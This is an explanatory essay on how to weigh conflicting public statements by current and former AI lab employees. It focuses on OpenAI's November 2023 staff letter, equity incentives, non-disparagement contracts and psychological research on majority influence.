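# When Current and Former Employees of an AI Lab Contradict Each Other

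## Who the insiders are and what limits what they say

Much of what the public knows about safety at artificial intelligence companies comes from people who work at them or used to. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind build their most capable systems in private. Outsiders see the finished product and the documents the company publishes with it. Employees see some of the testing, the deadlines and the arguments over whether a system is ready, and their accounts often conflict. In the best-known case, in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Later disputes have been between current staff and former colleagues who resigned or were fired.

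How much weight to give the number of insiders on each side depends first on who is speaking and on what terms. Outsiders who cannot check the facts may rely on that number. If most people at a company stand by it, they may see its few critics as an unhappy and probably mistaken minority.

Insider testimony is a public or sworn statement about a company by someone who works or worked there, based on what they learned in the job. Competing testimony means statements by two or more insiders of the same company that are incompatible as they stand, or that someone publicly presents as incompatible. Many apparent contradictions come only from how the statements are presented. One engineer may say that a test was rushed and another that she is proud of the safety team, and both may be right. A dissenter is a current or former insider who publicly criticises the company's leadership or safety record.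 A defender is a current employee who publicly supports that leadership or record against a dissenter. A mass letter is a single statement signed by a large number of employees.

An official statement from the company, such as a spokesperson's denial, gives the company's position, usually after lawyers and managers have reviewed it. It may well be accurate, and it may draw on records that no single employee has seen, but it does not count as another witness's account because nobody vouches for it from personal experience.

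### Who speaks

Executives know the most about decisions at the top, but they also write the company's position. A chief executive who describes what he knew and when is therefore both giving testimony and defending the company.

Safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour, study ways to control them or advise on whether to release them. They are a small part of the workforce and usually see the disputed matters most closely. Most other employees write software, run computing clusters, sell products or handle contracts. They can speak with authority about their own work and how managers treat them, but may know about a particular safety decision only second-hand.

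People who resign can choose when to leave and how much to explain, but people the company dismisses cannot, and there is nearly always a rival account of why they left. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is an early example. In *OpenAI #8*, the commentator Zvi summarised Aschenbrenner's account. Aschenbrenner says he shared a memo with the board about weak security, and that the company later fired him for leaking information that he says was not confidential. He also says OpenAI told him he would have kept his job had it not been for the memo. This is only his side, and OpenAI had not responded to it more than a week later.

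In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The paper adds that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. An outsider would find it just as hard to rule out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a similar dispute in October 2026. Three dismissed employees said that OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers, and the company said they had mishandled sensitive information.

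### Shares and who may sell them

Business Insider explains that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, with staff accepting a relatively low starting salary in return for a stake that may one day be worth millions. The shares vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years. Anyone who leaves early normally forfeits the unvested part.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no open market. Employees generally wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges with outside investors and whose rules it sets. In one such sale, described in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024), roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees could each sell up to $10 million of stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share, provided they had received their stock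 units more than two years earlier. The company then had more than 2,000 employees, so most were still waiting for such a chance. The potential payout has since grown. The February 2024 employee share sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported plans for current and former staff to sell about $6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion.

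OpenAI's rules for selling stock have favoured current employees. In at least two early tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of stock, while former employees could sell only $2 million and typically had to wait months longer, according to a June 2024 CNBC report reposted by Newsio. Earlier offers also penalised former employees who had joined a competitor, as Goldman notes. That same June, OpenAI told staff that both groups would take part equally from then on. But in the SoftBank sale six months later, current staff had priority if sellers offered more stock than SoftBank would buy. They could count on selling the full $10 million, compared with only $2 million for former staff.

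Anthropic went public in November 2026. Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026) put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though a typical employee presumably has much less, because the largest holders raise the average. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Insiders can sell more shares in stages over the following year. Once those restrictions lapse, the company no longer decides which holders may sell. In the meantime, anything that lowers the share price, including a public row about safety, loses money for the people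 who hold the stock.

Former employees can be shareholders too, and those who still own stock speak against their own financial interest when they criticize the lab. Someone who has moved to a rival may gain from criticizing the lab, and may also still own its stock. Goldman notes that three Anthropic leaders who left OpenAI in 2021 seemed to qualify for the SoftBank sale, if they still held OpenAI shares.

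Money limits what current staff say, and so does having to keep working with the people whose judgement they question, who own shares as well.

### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and OpenAI's exit papers

In a confidentiality clause, an employee promises not to reveal trade secrets, unreleased products or internal documents. Nearly every technology company uses one, and it usually still applies after the employee leaves. A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, so someone who has signed one may breach it by saying that the company is reckless, even if every fact behind the remark is already public.

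In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had tied departing employees' equity to an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage reproduced by the software developer Willison (2024). Business Insider quoted a California employment lawyer who had told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, put nearly $2 million at risk by declining to sign, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

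Altman replied within days that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then published leaked papers, including incorporation documents from April 2023 with Altman's signature. Gizmodo noted that some departing employees had only a week to decide. Piper also reported that when staff pushed back, the company warned that they could be excluded from future tender offers, which would have left them with shares they could not sell.

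Altman signed the terms, but his signature does not show that he had the clause in mind or knew how managers were using it. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in an April 2025 court declaration of lying directly to employees about how much he knew. Altman's account and Markov's cannot both be true. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, and a reader may suspect a competitor's motive. Still, the charge concerns what Altman told his own staff, which a former employee is in a position to know.

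On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and apologised. According to the statement Quartz carried, it released former staff from their existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A clause is mutual if the company also promises not to criticise the leaver. Senior people were probably the most likely to have negotiated a mutual clause, so the exception may have covered some of those with the most to tell.

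The secrecy of the terms did more damage to the public record than the ban on criticism. Before May 2024, outsiders who noticed that few former OpenAI employees complained had no way of knowing that a contract might be the reason. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, left that same month with a bland announcement about a new project. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* discussed his reticence alongside the newly exposed terms, but tact would explain his reticence equally well. The terms also did not silence everyone. Jan Leike, who resigned in the same week, publicly questioned the company's commitment to studying long-term risks.

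Such restrictions still exist. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that contracts at Google DeepMind bar staff from criticising the company even after they leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many had signed as a condition of getting the job, and that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. Google says it does not plan to enforce the clause against people who leave. It has begun removing the clause from new contracts but has not changed existing ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. A clause that no court would uphold can still deter employees who do not want to risk testing it in court.

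The law gives insiders limited protection. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. California has since passed an AI law with whistleblower provisions, but Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies.

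### What a filtered statement is worth

The public therefore hears only part of what either group thinks. Pay, loyalty and contracts discourage current staff from criticizing the lab and make it easy to praise. Contracts and remaining shares also discourage some former staff from speaking, while a grievance or a job at a rival may prompt others to speak out. These pressures don't make a statement false, but they affect how much it should change a listener's mind. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

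One employee's criticism can be stronger evidence than another's praise, even if praise is far more common whether or not the criticism is true. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a company tested its latest model's safety thoroughly or cut the tests short. An employee then posts that the testing was thorough. Suppose 30 in 100 employees would post this if it were true, and 20 in 100 would post it even if the tests had been cut short, out of loyalty or because they had no view of the testing. The likelihood ratio is 30 to 20, or 1.5, so the listener should now put the chance that the testing was thorough at 60%. Suppose instead that the listener hears only from a different employee, who posts that the company cut the tests short. If 4 in 100 employees would post this when it was true and 1 in 100 when it was not, the ratio is 4, and the listener should put the chance that the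 tests were cut short at 80%.

In the same example, suppose fear of losing their shares silences three-quarters of would-be critics, whether they are right or wrong. The 4 and the 1 both fall by three-quarters, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1. There are fewer critics, but they are no less credible. If resentment instead raises the number who would make the accusation falsely from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, the ratio falls to 4 to 3, and the post is very weak evidence.

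### The argument from numbers

The argument from numbers is the inference that dissenters are unrepresentative and probably wrong because most of their colleagues say otherwise. People seldom spell it out. Laid out in full, it needs five premises:

1. A signature or a public defence expresses what the person believes. This fails where there is preference falsification, which means expressing in public a view that differs from one's private view because of social or material pressure.
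2. Each further voice adds information. How much it adds depends on independence, the degree to which witnesses reached their views separately and not from one another or from a shared source.
3. Current staff are a fair sample of those who know the company. Selection by leaving can spoil the sample: if people who disagree with the company leave at a higher rate than others, the remaining workforce will look more contented than the full set of people with inside knowledge. The denominator matters as well, meaning the group against which one counts the signatories or dissenters. Ten critics are a sliver of all staff and may be a large share of the safety staff.
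4. Current staff were in a position to see what the dissenters describe. Much of what defenders offer is negative testimony, a statement that the speaker did not see or hear of the thing alleged, and its value depends on whether they would have seen it had it happened.
5. Both sides are answering the same question. "Is this a good place to work?" and "Did the company keep its safety promises?" can have different answers.

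These premises are supposed to show that the dissenters are unrepresentative and probably wrong. The first, third and fifth are needed to show that the dissenters are unrepresentative of the people who know the company. Showing that they are probably wrong also requires that the majority was able to observe the events and formed its opinion in more than one place. For example, an employee who was alone with the chief executive when he made a decision is highly unrepresentative, but may be the only employee who knows what he said.

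## The November 2023 OpenAI letter and why people signed it

One premise of the argument from numbers is that a signature expresses what the signer believes. The letter that OpenAI's staff sent to their board on 20 November 2023 is a good test of this, because about 97% of the company signed within a day and some signatories have since explained why, two of them under oath.

### From the dismissal to the return

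In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Helen Toner, then a director, said in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that the board's purpose was to put the company's public mission ahead of profit and investors' interests. On 16 November she and three other directors voted on a 15-minute video call to remove Altman. The others were Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, when Altman heard the news the next day, he asked how he could help and promised to support an interim chief executive, but within hours he had changed his mind and was fighting the board.

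The directors told the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. Brockman resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed him. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo, which soon leaked. It said the cause of Altman's firing was "a breakdown in communication" and not malfeasance or any problem with finances, safety or security. Lightcap's phrase is compatible with the board's complaint about candour, but employees who read the memo may well have concluded that Altman had done nothing serious.

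Talks over the weekend failed. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. A memo to staff that night again cited Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency", according to Gulf News. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group and would take any colleagues who wanted to join them. The staff letter came out on Monday morning. On Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle to bring Altman back. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) dates the formal announcement to 29 November.

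### What the signatories wrote

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the full letter, most of which is about the board. The signatories wrote that the way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had jeopardized all of OpenAI's work, and that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and of replacing Murati against the company's interests. They also alleged that the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", a remark that angered many people at the time.

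The signatories demanded that every current director resign, and that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman and appoint two new lead independent directors. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former member of Congress. If the board refused, they might leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. The threat is worded inconsistently, since the signatories "may choose to resign" in one sentence and "will take this step imminently" two sentences later. An employee with no firm plan to leave could honestly sign the first version.

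The signatories never wrote in the letter that Altman had been candid with the board. The closest they came was to complain that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests for specific facts. A lack of written evidence is a fair reason to doubt an accusation, but it does not show that the accusation is false.

Few of the employees who signed the letter were in a position to rebut the board's claim that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. When Helen Toner, a former director, finally gave examples in May 2024, she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI startup fund. An engineer or a salesperson would not normally know what the chief executive had told his directors about either. Much of the letter is also second-hand, because it recounts talks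 between the directors and "the leadership team", and most signers belonged to neither group. They presumably learned of those talks from managers who wanted Altman back.

The staff got most of what they asked for. Altman returned as chief executive, and Taylor became chairman of a new three-member board. The other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, who stayed on even though the signatories had demanded that the whole board resign. Altman did not get a seat. Nobody had to carry out the threat to leave, so it is hard to tell from the outcome how many people meant it.

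### How the count grew

Journalists and employees published several counts of signatories on 20 November, using different totals for OpenAI's staff. The journalist Kara Swisher published the first, writing that 505 of 700 employees had signed. Engadget reported her figure and later updated its story to more than 700 of about 770. The Decoder (2023) relayed two counts from OpenAI employees, first about 650 and then 730. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, gives the highest count, citing sources who said 747 of 770 had signed by the end of the day.

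| Signatures | Total staff used | Share | Share of 770 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 505 | 700 | 72% | 66% | Engadget |
| About 650 | 770 | 84% | 84% | The Decoder |
| More than 700 | About 770 | At least 91% | At least 91% | Engadget |
| 730 | 770 | 95% | 95% | The Decoder |
| 747 | 770 | 97% | 97% | The Irish Times |

On the larger staff total, the first count falls from 72% to 66%. That is still a large majority, but about a third of the company had not signed when the letter became public. Most of that third signed during the day. Unlike the first signers, they already knew when they decided that most of their colleagues had signed and that anyone could see who had not.

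By the final count, 23 people had not signed. Some may have opposed the letter, and others may have been on holiday or not got round to it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the safety researcher whose later dismissal he and OpenAI explain differently, is one of the few who have given a reason. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that by Monday morning he thought the board probably should resign, because it had lost too much of the employees' trust. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. It did call for two "lead independent directors", so he presumably thought two were not enough. He therefore did not sign even though he agreed with the letter's main demand, while the 747 who signed include people who distrusted Altman.

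### Possible reasons for signing

There is good evidence that some employees had real confidence in Altman. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job or there was a letter to sign. They gave up senior positions at one of the most sought-after employers in the industry, a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. On Saturday night, most of the staff publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman in what SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, called "the night of a hundred hearts". This was more than a day before the letter, so the letter did not create the support.

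Posting a heart in public is easy, though, and Murati was among those who did it. In 2026 she gave sworn testimony highly critical of Altman. The slogan that several employees posted on Monday, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", did not mention him, and someone could post it out of loyalty to their coworkers. Toner has also said that many employees loved their teams and cared about their work, which would make them want the company to survive under almost any chief executive.

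Anger at the board explains much of the letter's text, and people could feel it without thinking highly of Altman. The directors had removed him without warning and would not tell his staff what he had done. According to a Neowin headline, even Shear, whom they had just chosen to replace him, said they had handled the removal "very badly". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a board that had come to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. Aschenbrenner did not sign the letter but thought the board should resign, which shows that this anger extended beyond Altman's supporters.

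The directors had some reason to keep their plan secret before the vote. Toner said they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he got any hint of it, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. That does not explain why they still told the staff so little after he knew. Toner has said that an internal investigation later limited what she could say in public, but the staff were asking for facts over the weekend, when a few examples might have changed some minds.

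Many employees also feared that OpenAI would collapse. Toner says people inside the company heard early on that the only alternative to its destruction was Altman's immediate return, with a new board of his choosing and no accountability. She points out that the eventual settlement was neither, but she had been on the losing side and made the point with hindsight. On the Monday, collapse looked plausible to people with no stake in the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wondered whether OpenAI would still exist. According to The Irish Times, competitors were already "crawling all over" its staff and some customers were looking for other suppliers.

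In 2025, a former employee who had signed the letter described this fear bluntly to a journalist, saying that many colleagues had not really trusted Altman even then but thought they had to choose between signing and letting the company die. This kind of evidence damages the first premise most, because it comes from a signatory and concerns the belief that the signature was supposed to express. But it is also one anonymous person's impression of what "many" others thought, given a year and a half later by someone who had become a critic of the company.

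The collapse would have cost employees a great deal of money. A tender offer at the $86 billion valuation was already under way, with the investment firm Thrive Capital, possibly with others, due to buy their shares. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the letter that the offer was due to end at the start of December, that the buyers had not yet sent the money and that the deal would almost certainly fail unless Altman returned. Over the weekend, the sale had looked more or less likely as his chances of returning changed. The Information spoke to three former employees who had planned to sell, and by Saturday they expected either no sale or a lower price. That night it reported that the sale appeared safe because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

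Base salaries at OpenAI usually started at $300,000, and a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, which summarised Business Insider's December 2023 interviews with current and former staff. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. The signatory who spoke in 2025 remembered many conversations, on the company's Slack and elsewhere, about how the crisis would affect the tender.

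In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general, who was reviewing the company's restructuring plan, to defend the company against a coalition of charities and community groups. They said there was "zero support" for what they took to be the coalition's claim, that employees backed Altman in a cash grab motivated "solely" by their financial stakes. They were probably right about "solely". An employee can want the money and also admire Altman, and would find it hard to say afterwards which had mattered more. But signatories and their colleagues have said that the sale influenced people, which clearly supports that weaker claim. OpenAI went ahead with the sale after Altman's return. It gave employees an extra month to opt in, according to the title of a 2023 news report in a bibliography kept by the writer Gwern. The sale closed in February 2024 at the planned valuation.

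Colleagues also pressured one another. Sohail writes that some of the employees who spoke to Business Insider had felt pressed to sign, and Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had refused "despite pressure to do so". Toner says that staff were also afraid of Altman. She said some had seen him retaliate against critics, and once other employees began calling for his return, those who had seen this found it very hard to object because he might stay in power and make their lives miserable. She did not name any of them, and she had a clear interest in an explanation that made the board's defeat look less like a vote of no confidence. Still, her account fits what a cautious employee would have seen on Monday afternoon, when the letter had more than 700 names and Altman seemed likely to return.

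Some people have tried to infer how much pressure employees felt to sign from what happened to those who refused. Aschenbrenner said that the two most senior non-signatories were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, and both had left by the time he spoke. He had lost his own job that spring. He says a company lawyer had interviewed him beforehand, asking whether he was loyal to OpenAI and what he had been doing during the board crisis. Zvi argued that if a large share of the non-signatories had left within six months, then at best they had felt unwelcome or come to think their work was harmful. If OpenAI had frozen them out, he added, that would suggest that many others had signed to avoid the same treatment. This reasoning is plausible, but it rests on three of about 23 non-signatories, and people who disagree with a company's direction often leave by choice.

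The number of signatories who acted under pressure is unknown. In a 2025 online discussion, one person who knew several reluctant signatories guessed that such signatories were a minority. They added that anyone who had signed out of fear would probably not admit it to people they did not know well, so even a friend's estimate could be too low.

Some employees treated the letter as a bargaining move. A former employee still in touch with the staff told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Employees saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and some had left large companies to get away from that. Microsoft had also agreed only verbally to match their pay, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for the OpenAI equity they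 would lose.

Even if they did not go to Microsoft, the employees might still have left OpenAI. DailyAI adds that insiders described the staff as ready to act on the threat, but more likely to join other AI startups. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers, and the AI company Inflection was openly recruiting them. Altman's side also had a plan for a backup company called "Phoenix", which they designed at his house the morning after his dismissal, according to Farnam Street's summary of a later interview with Brockman. The threat to leave OpenAI was therefore more credible than the threat to go to Microsoft. According to The Irish Times, the directors were at first prepared to find out whether staff would really quit.

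Most signatories probably had more than one of these reasons, and only confidence in Altman has much bearing on whether he had been candid with the board. Anger at the directors, fear for the company and the hope of selling shares would have led people to sign whether or not he had misled the directors. The letter is therefore weak evidence that he was candid. Suppose there was a 90% chance of a near-unanimous letter if Altman had been candid, and a 75% chance if he had not. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that he was candid at about 55%. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks employees would have abandoned a dishonest chief executive would put the second much lower. But Murati and Sutskever, who were among the people with the strongest doubts about his honesty, both signed.

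### What signatories said under oath

*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission for which he had helped found and fund the company. The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest.

Sutskever's testimony is the most striking because he had been on both sides. He voted for the dismissal on Thursday, and The Irish Times reported that staff increasingly pressed him over the weekend to change his mind. By Monday he and Murati had signed the letter, as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* confirmed at the time. He was still a director, so he had signed a letter that called for his own resignation and said he was incapable of overseeing the company. That morning he also posted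 on X that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite OpenAI.

Sutskever had not withdrawn his accusation when he signed the letter, although many readers took his signature as a retraction. In court he confirmed that he had written a memo for the board in 2023 that described a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. He could believe the memo and still sign because, he said, he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and that the memo was 52 pages long. A later section discusses where the memo's contents came from, which affects how much it proves.

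His explanation is plausible but convenient, because it lets him stand by his criticism of Altman without defending the board's plan or his own retreat from it. He also had a financial reason to save the company. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. That stake also makes his criticism more credible, since he was testifying against the head of a company he still partly owned, but he now runs a competing startup, Safe Superintelligence.

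Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on AI safety policy, also testified that she had signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft. Although the signatories were ostensibly promising to go there, Campbell signed to make sure that nobody had to, much like the employees who told Business Insider they had been bluffing.

In recorded testimony, Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things, was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman disputed the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest. Because Murati also signed the letter and publicly supported him that weekend, her testimony makes it harder to read the letter as a judgement on his honesty. It does not establish what she hoped to achieve by signing.

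Sutskever's and Campbell's reasons for signing do not show why some 745 other people signed. Neither was a typical signatory. Sutskever was the only one who had voted for the dismissal, and Campbell worked on safety, as only a small part of the staff did. Lawyers also call witnesses for what they can add to a case, so a contented product engineer who had signed because she thought Altman was a good chief executive would have had little reason to appear. The two accounts show that someone could sign while distrusting Altman or wanting to stay away from Microsoft, but not how common either was.

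### Former employees who spoke that week

People who had already left OpenAI could not sign the employees' letter, and some of them had a very different view of Altman. On 21 November, the day OpenAI agreed in principle to his return, an anonymous letter to the board began to circulate online. The writers described themselves as former employees who had left during a period of turmoil and had kept quiet for fear of repercussions. They alleged that OpenAI had pushed out a significant number of staff to ease its move towards a for-profit model, and they urged the directors to investigate Altman thoroughly. They accused Altman and Brockman of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation".

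Musk shared a link to the letter that day, which gave it a large audience. Gizmodo reprinted it but described it as "supposedly" by former employees. The Sociable's *Elon Musk Reveals Letter Exposing Allegations Against Sam Altman* (2023) attributed it to former employees without that qualifier, and noted that the post Musk had linked to, on the code-sharing site GitHub, was already gone. Readers have since had to rely on copies. A user of the discussion site Lemmy, Yσɠƚԋσʂ, posted one with a note that the text came from a shared online document that no longer loaded.

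The letter's text is known from copies, but nobody has publicly established who wrote it, how many people did, or whether they had worked at OpenAI. Fear of retaliation would explain the anonymity, and the exit agreements that became public six months later make that fear easier to believe, but a hoaxer would also have stayed anonymous. Musk's involvement does not make the letter more credible. He had fallen out with Altman years earlier and had started a rival AI company that year, and the letter alleged that Altman had acted partly out of a grudge against Musk. Without names, the letter's allegations need investigating and cannot count as insider testimony.

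One former employee, Geoffrey Irving, criticized Altman under his own name. Irving had worked under Altman for two years before moving to Google DeepMind, where he was a safety researcher. He wrote on X during the crisis that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions, and had been deceptive and manipulative towards other people, including his close friends. Irving's employer competed with OpenAI, and he gave no details that an outsider could check. But he was describing his own dealings with Altman, which very few of the 747 signatories had claimed to do. Many of them could probably also have said that Altman treated them well, and this would not have contradicted the rest of Irving's account.

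## How audiences weigh a majority against a few dissenters

Many people who followed the OpenAI crisis from outside learned that about 97% of the staff had signed the letter, and little about why. The signatures were weak evidence of Altman's candour, but someone who knew only the number could easily conclude that his critics spoke for almost nobody. Psychologists have studied how people respond when most others hold one view since the 1950s, mostly by showing them strangers' views on subjects such as the length of a line, a tax policy or genetically modified crops. Their results suggest that a mass letter makes dissent look unrepresentative, especially to readers who have no settled view of the company and do not know how the signatures came about. This is an inference, because none of the experiments below tested a disagreement between current and former staff of an AI company.

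### How the odd one out looks

People think less of someone whom everyone else contradicts, even when they know nothing about the subject or the speakers. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, showed 100 British adults the results of games in which three players had each picked one of three answers. The participants knew that each player had answered alone, but not what the games were or how good the players were. They estimated the chance that the first player was right, from 0 to 100, and rated that player's competence from 1 to 7. The results ranged from the other two players agreeing with each other against the first to all three agreeing, with two intermediate cases. Each of the three steps towards agreement added about 17 points to the estimated chance of being right and about 0.7 to the competence rating. The estimated chance was therefore about 50 points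 higher for a player with two supporters than for one with two united opponents.

This is a reasonable way to judge strangers. Pfänder and colleagues ran simulations and found that people who agree are more likely to be right, provided they answer independently and share no bias. They are also more likely to be competent, though this link is weaker because a capable person can end up in a minority by bad luck. Participants relied on agreement less than the simulations justified. Trusting a large majority of a company's staff is poorly justified mainly when the staff share a source or an incentive, or when they are answering a different question from the dissenters.

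A split of 747 signatories to 23 colleagues who did not sign is much larger and more lopsided than two players against one. *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs* (Oktar and Lombrozo, 2025) reviews evidence that people change their minds more when they hear the opinions of larger groups. In one study it describes, participants saw how many informants, up to about 30 on each side, had called a statement true or false. Their estimates of whether it was true closely matched those of a statistical model that accounted for the proportion on each side.

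In person, a group's influence soon stops growing as more people join it. LibreTexts' *Situational Determinants Of Conformity* describes a 1969 experiment in which Stanley Milgram planted groups of people on a New York street and counted how many passers-by looked up. The share rose steeply until the group reached five and then levelled off. Bond's *Group Size and Conformity* analyses 125 conformity experiments and argues that no single curve fits them all, because the effect of group size depends on the kind of influence. Someone reading about a staff letter at home is not being watched by the signatories, so more signatures probably continue to add some weight. These studies do not establish whether 97% impresses readers more than 80% would.

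Readers may also overestimate how strongly a majority feels. In *People Believe If 90% Prefer A over B, A Must Be Much Better than B*, Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau found that when 90% of people in a poll prefer one product to another, consumers infer that people like it far more on average, when usually they like it only slightly more. A signature doesn't show strength of feeling either. An employee who thought Altman marginally better than the alternatives added as much to the 97% as one who was devoted to him, and a reader who makes the consumers' mistake would assume both were devoted.

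### Many voices from one source

Most signatories presumably knew of the talks with the board only from their managers. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) used five online experiments, each with 240 adults, to test whether readers allow for this kind of shared source.

In the first, participants read invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four articles predicting that it would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting that it would not. A second group also read four articles against one, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve. Four different experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with the third group. One expert cited four times raised it by 13 points,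 and the 2-point gap could easily have been chance. Participants picked the experts' names out of a list at a rate well above chance, and the result held among those who remembered every source correctly.

The next experiments ruled out possible excuses for the participants' judgments. Readers of the first articles might have assumed that each of the four journalists had vetted the expert, so the second experiment used essays by students, who had no expertise to vet anyone. In the third, participants had to identify the sources before giving their opinion. In the fourth, they were first asked whether, in general, articles with different sources or a shared source were more believable, and half chose articles with different sources.

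| Experiment | Subject | Gain from four sources | Gain from one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Japanese economy, news articles | 15 | 13 |
| 2 | Swedish tax policy, student essays | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | As 1, sources identified first | 14 | 11 |
| 4 | As 1, only participants who preferred different sources | 20 | 14 |
| 5 | Bear sighting at a school | 23 | 4 |

*Points on a 100-point scale, compared with readers who saw one article on each side. Source: Yousif and colleagues.*

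The evidence that people completely ignore shared sources is weaker than the first two rows suggest. The 6-point gap in the fourth experiment was not statistically significant, but it came from only about 80 people, too few to rule out a modest discount. When Yousif and colleagues removed the most extreme ratings from the third experiment, participants gave the repeated source somewhat less weight, and the same happened when they reran the experiment.

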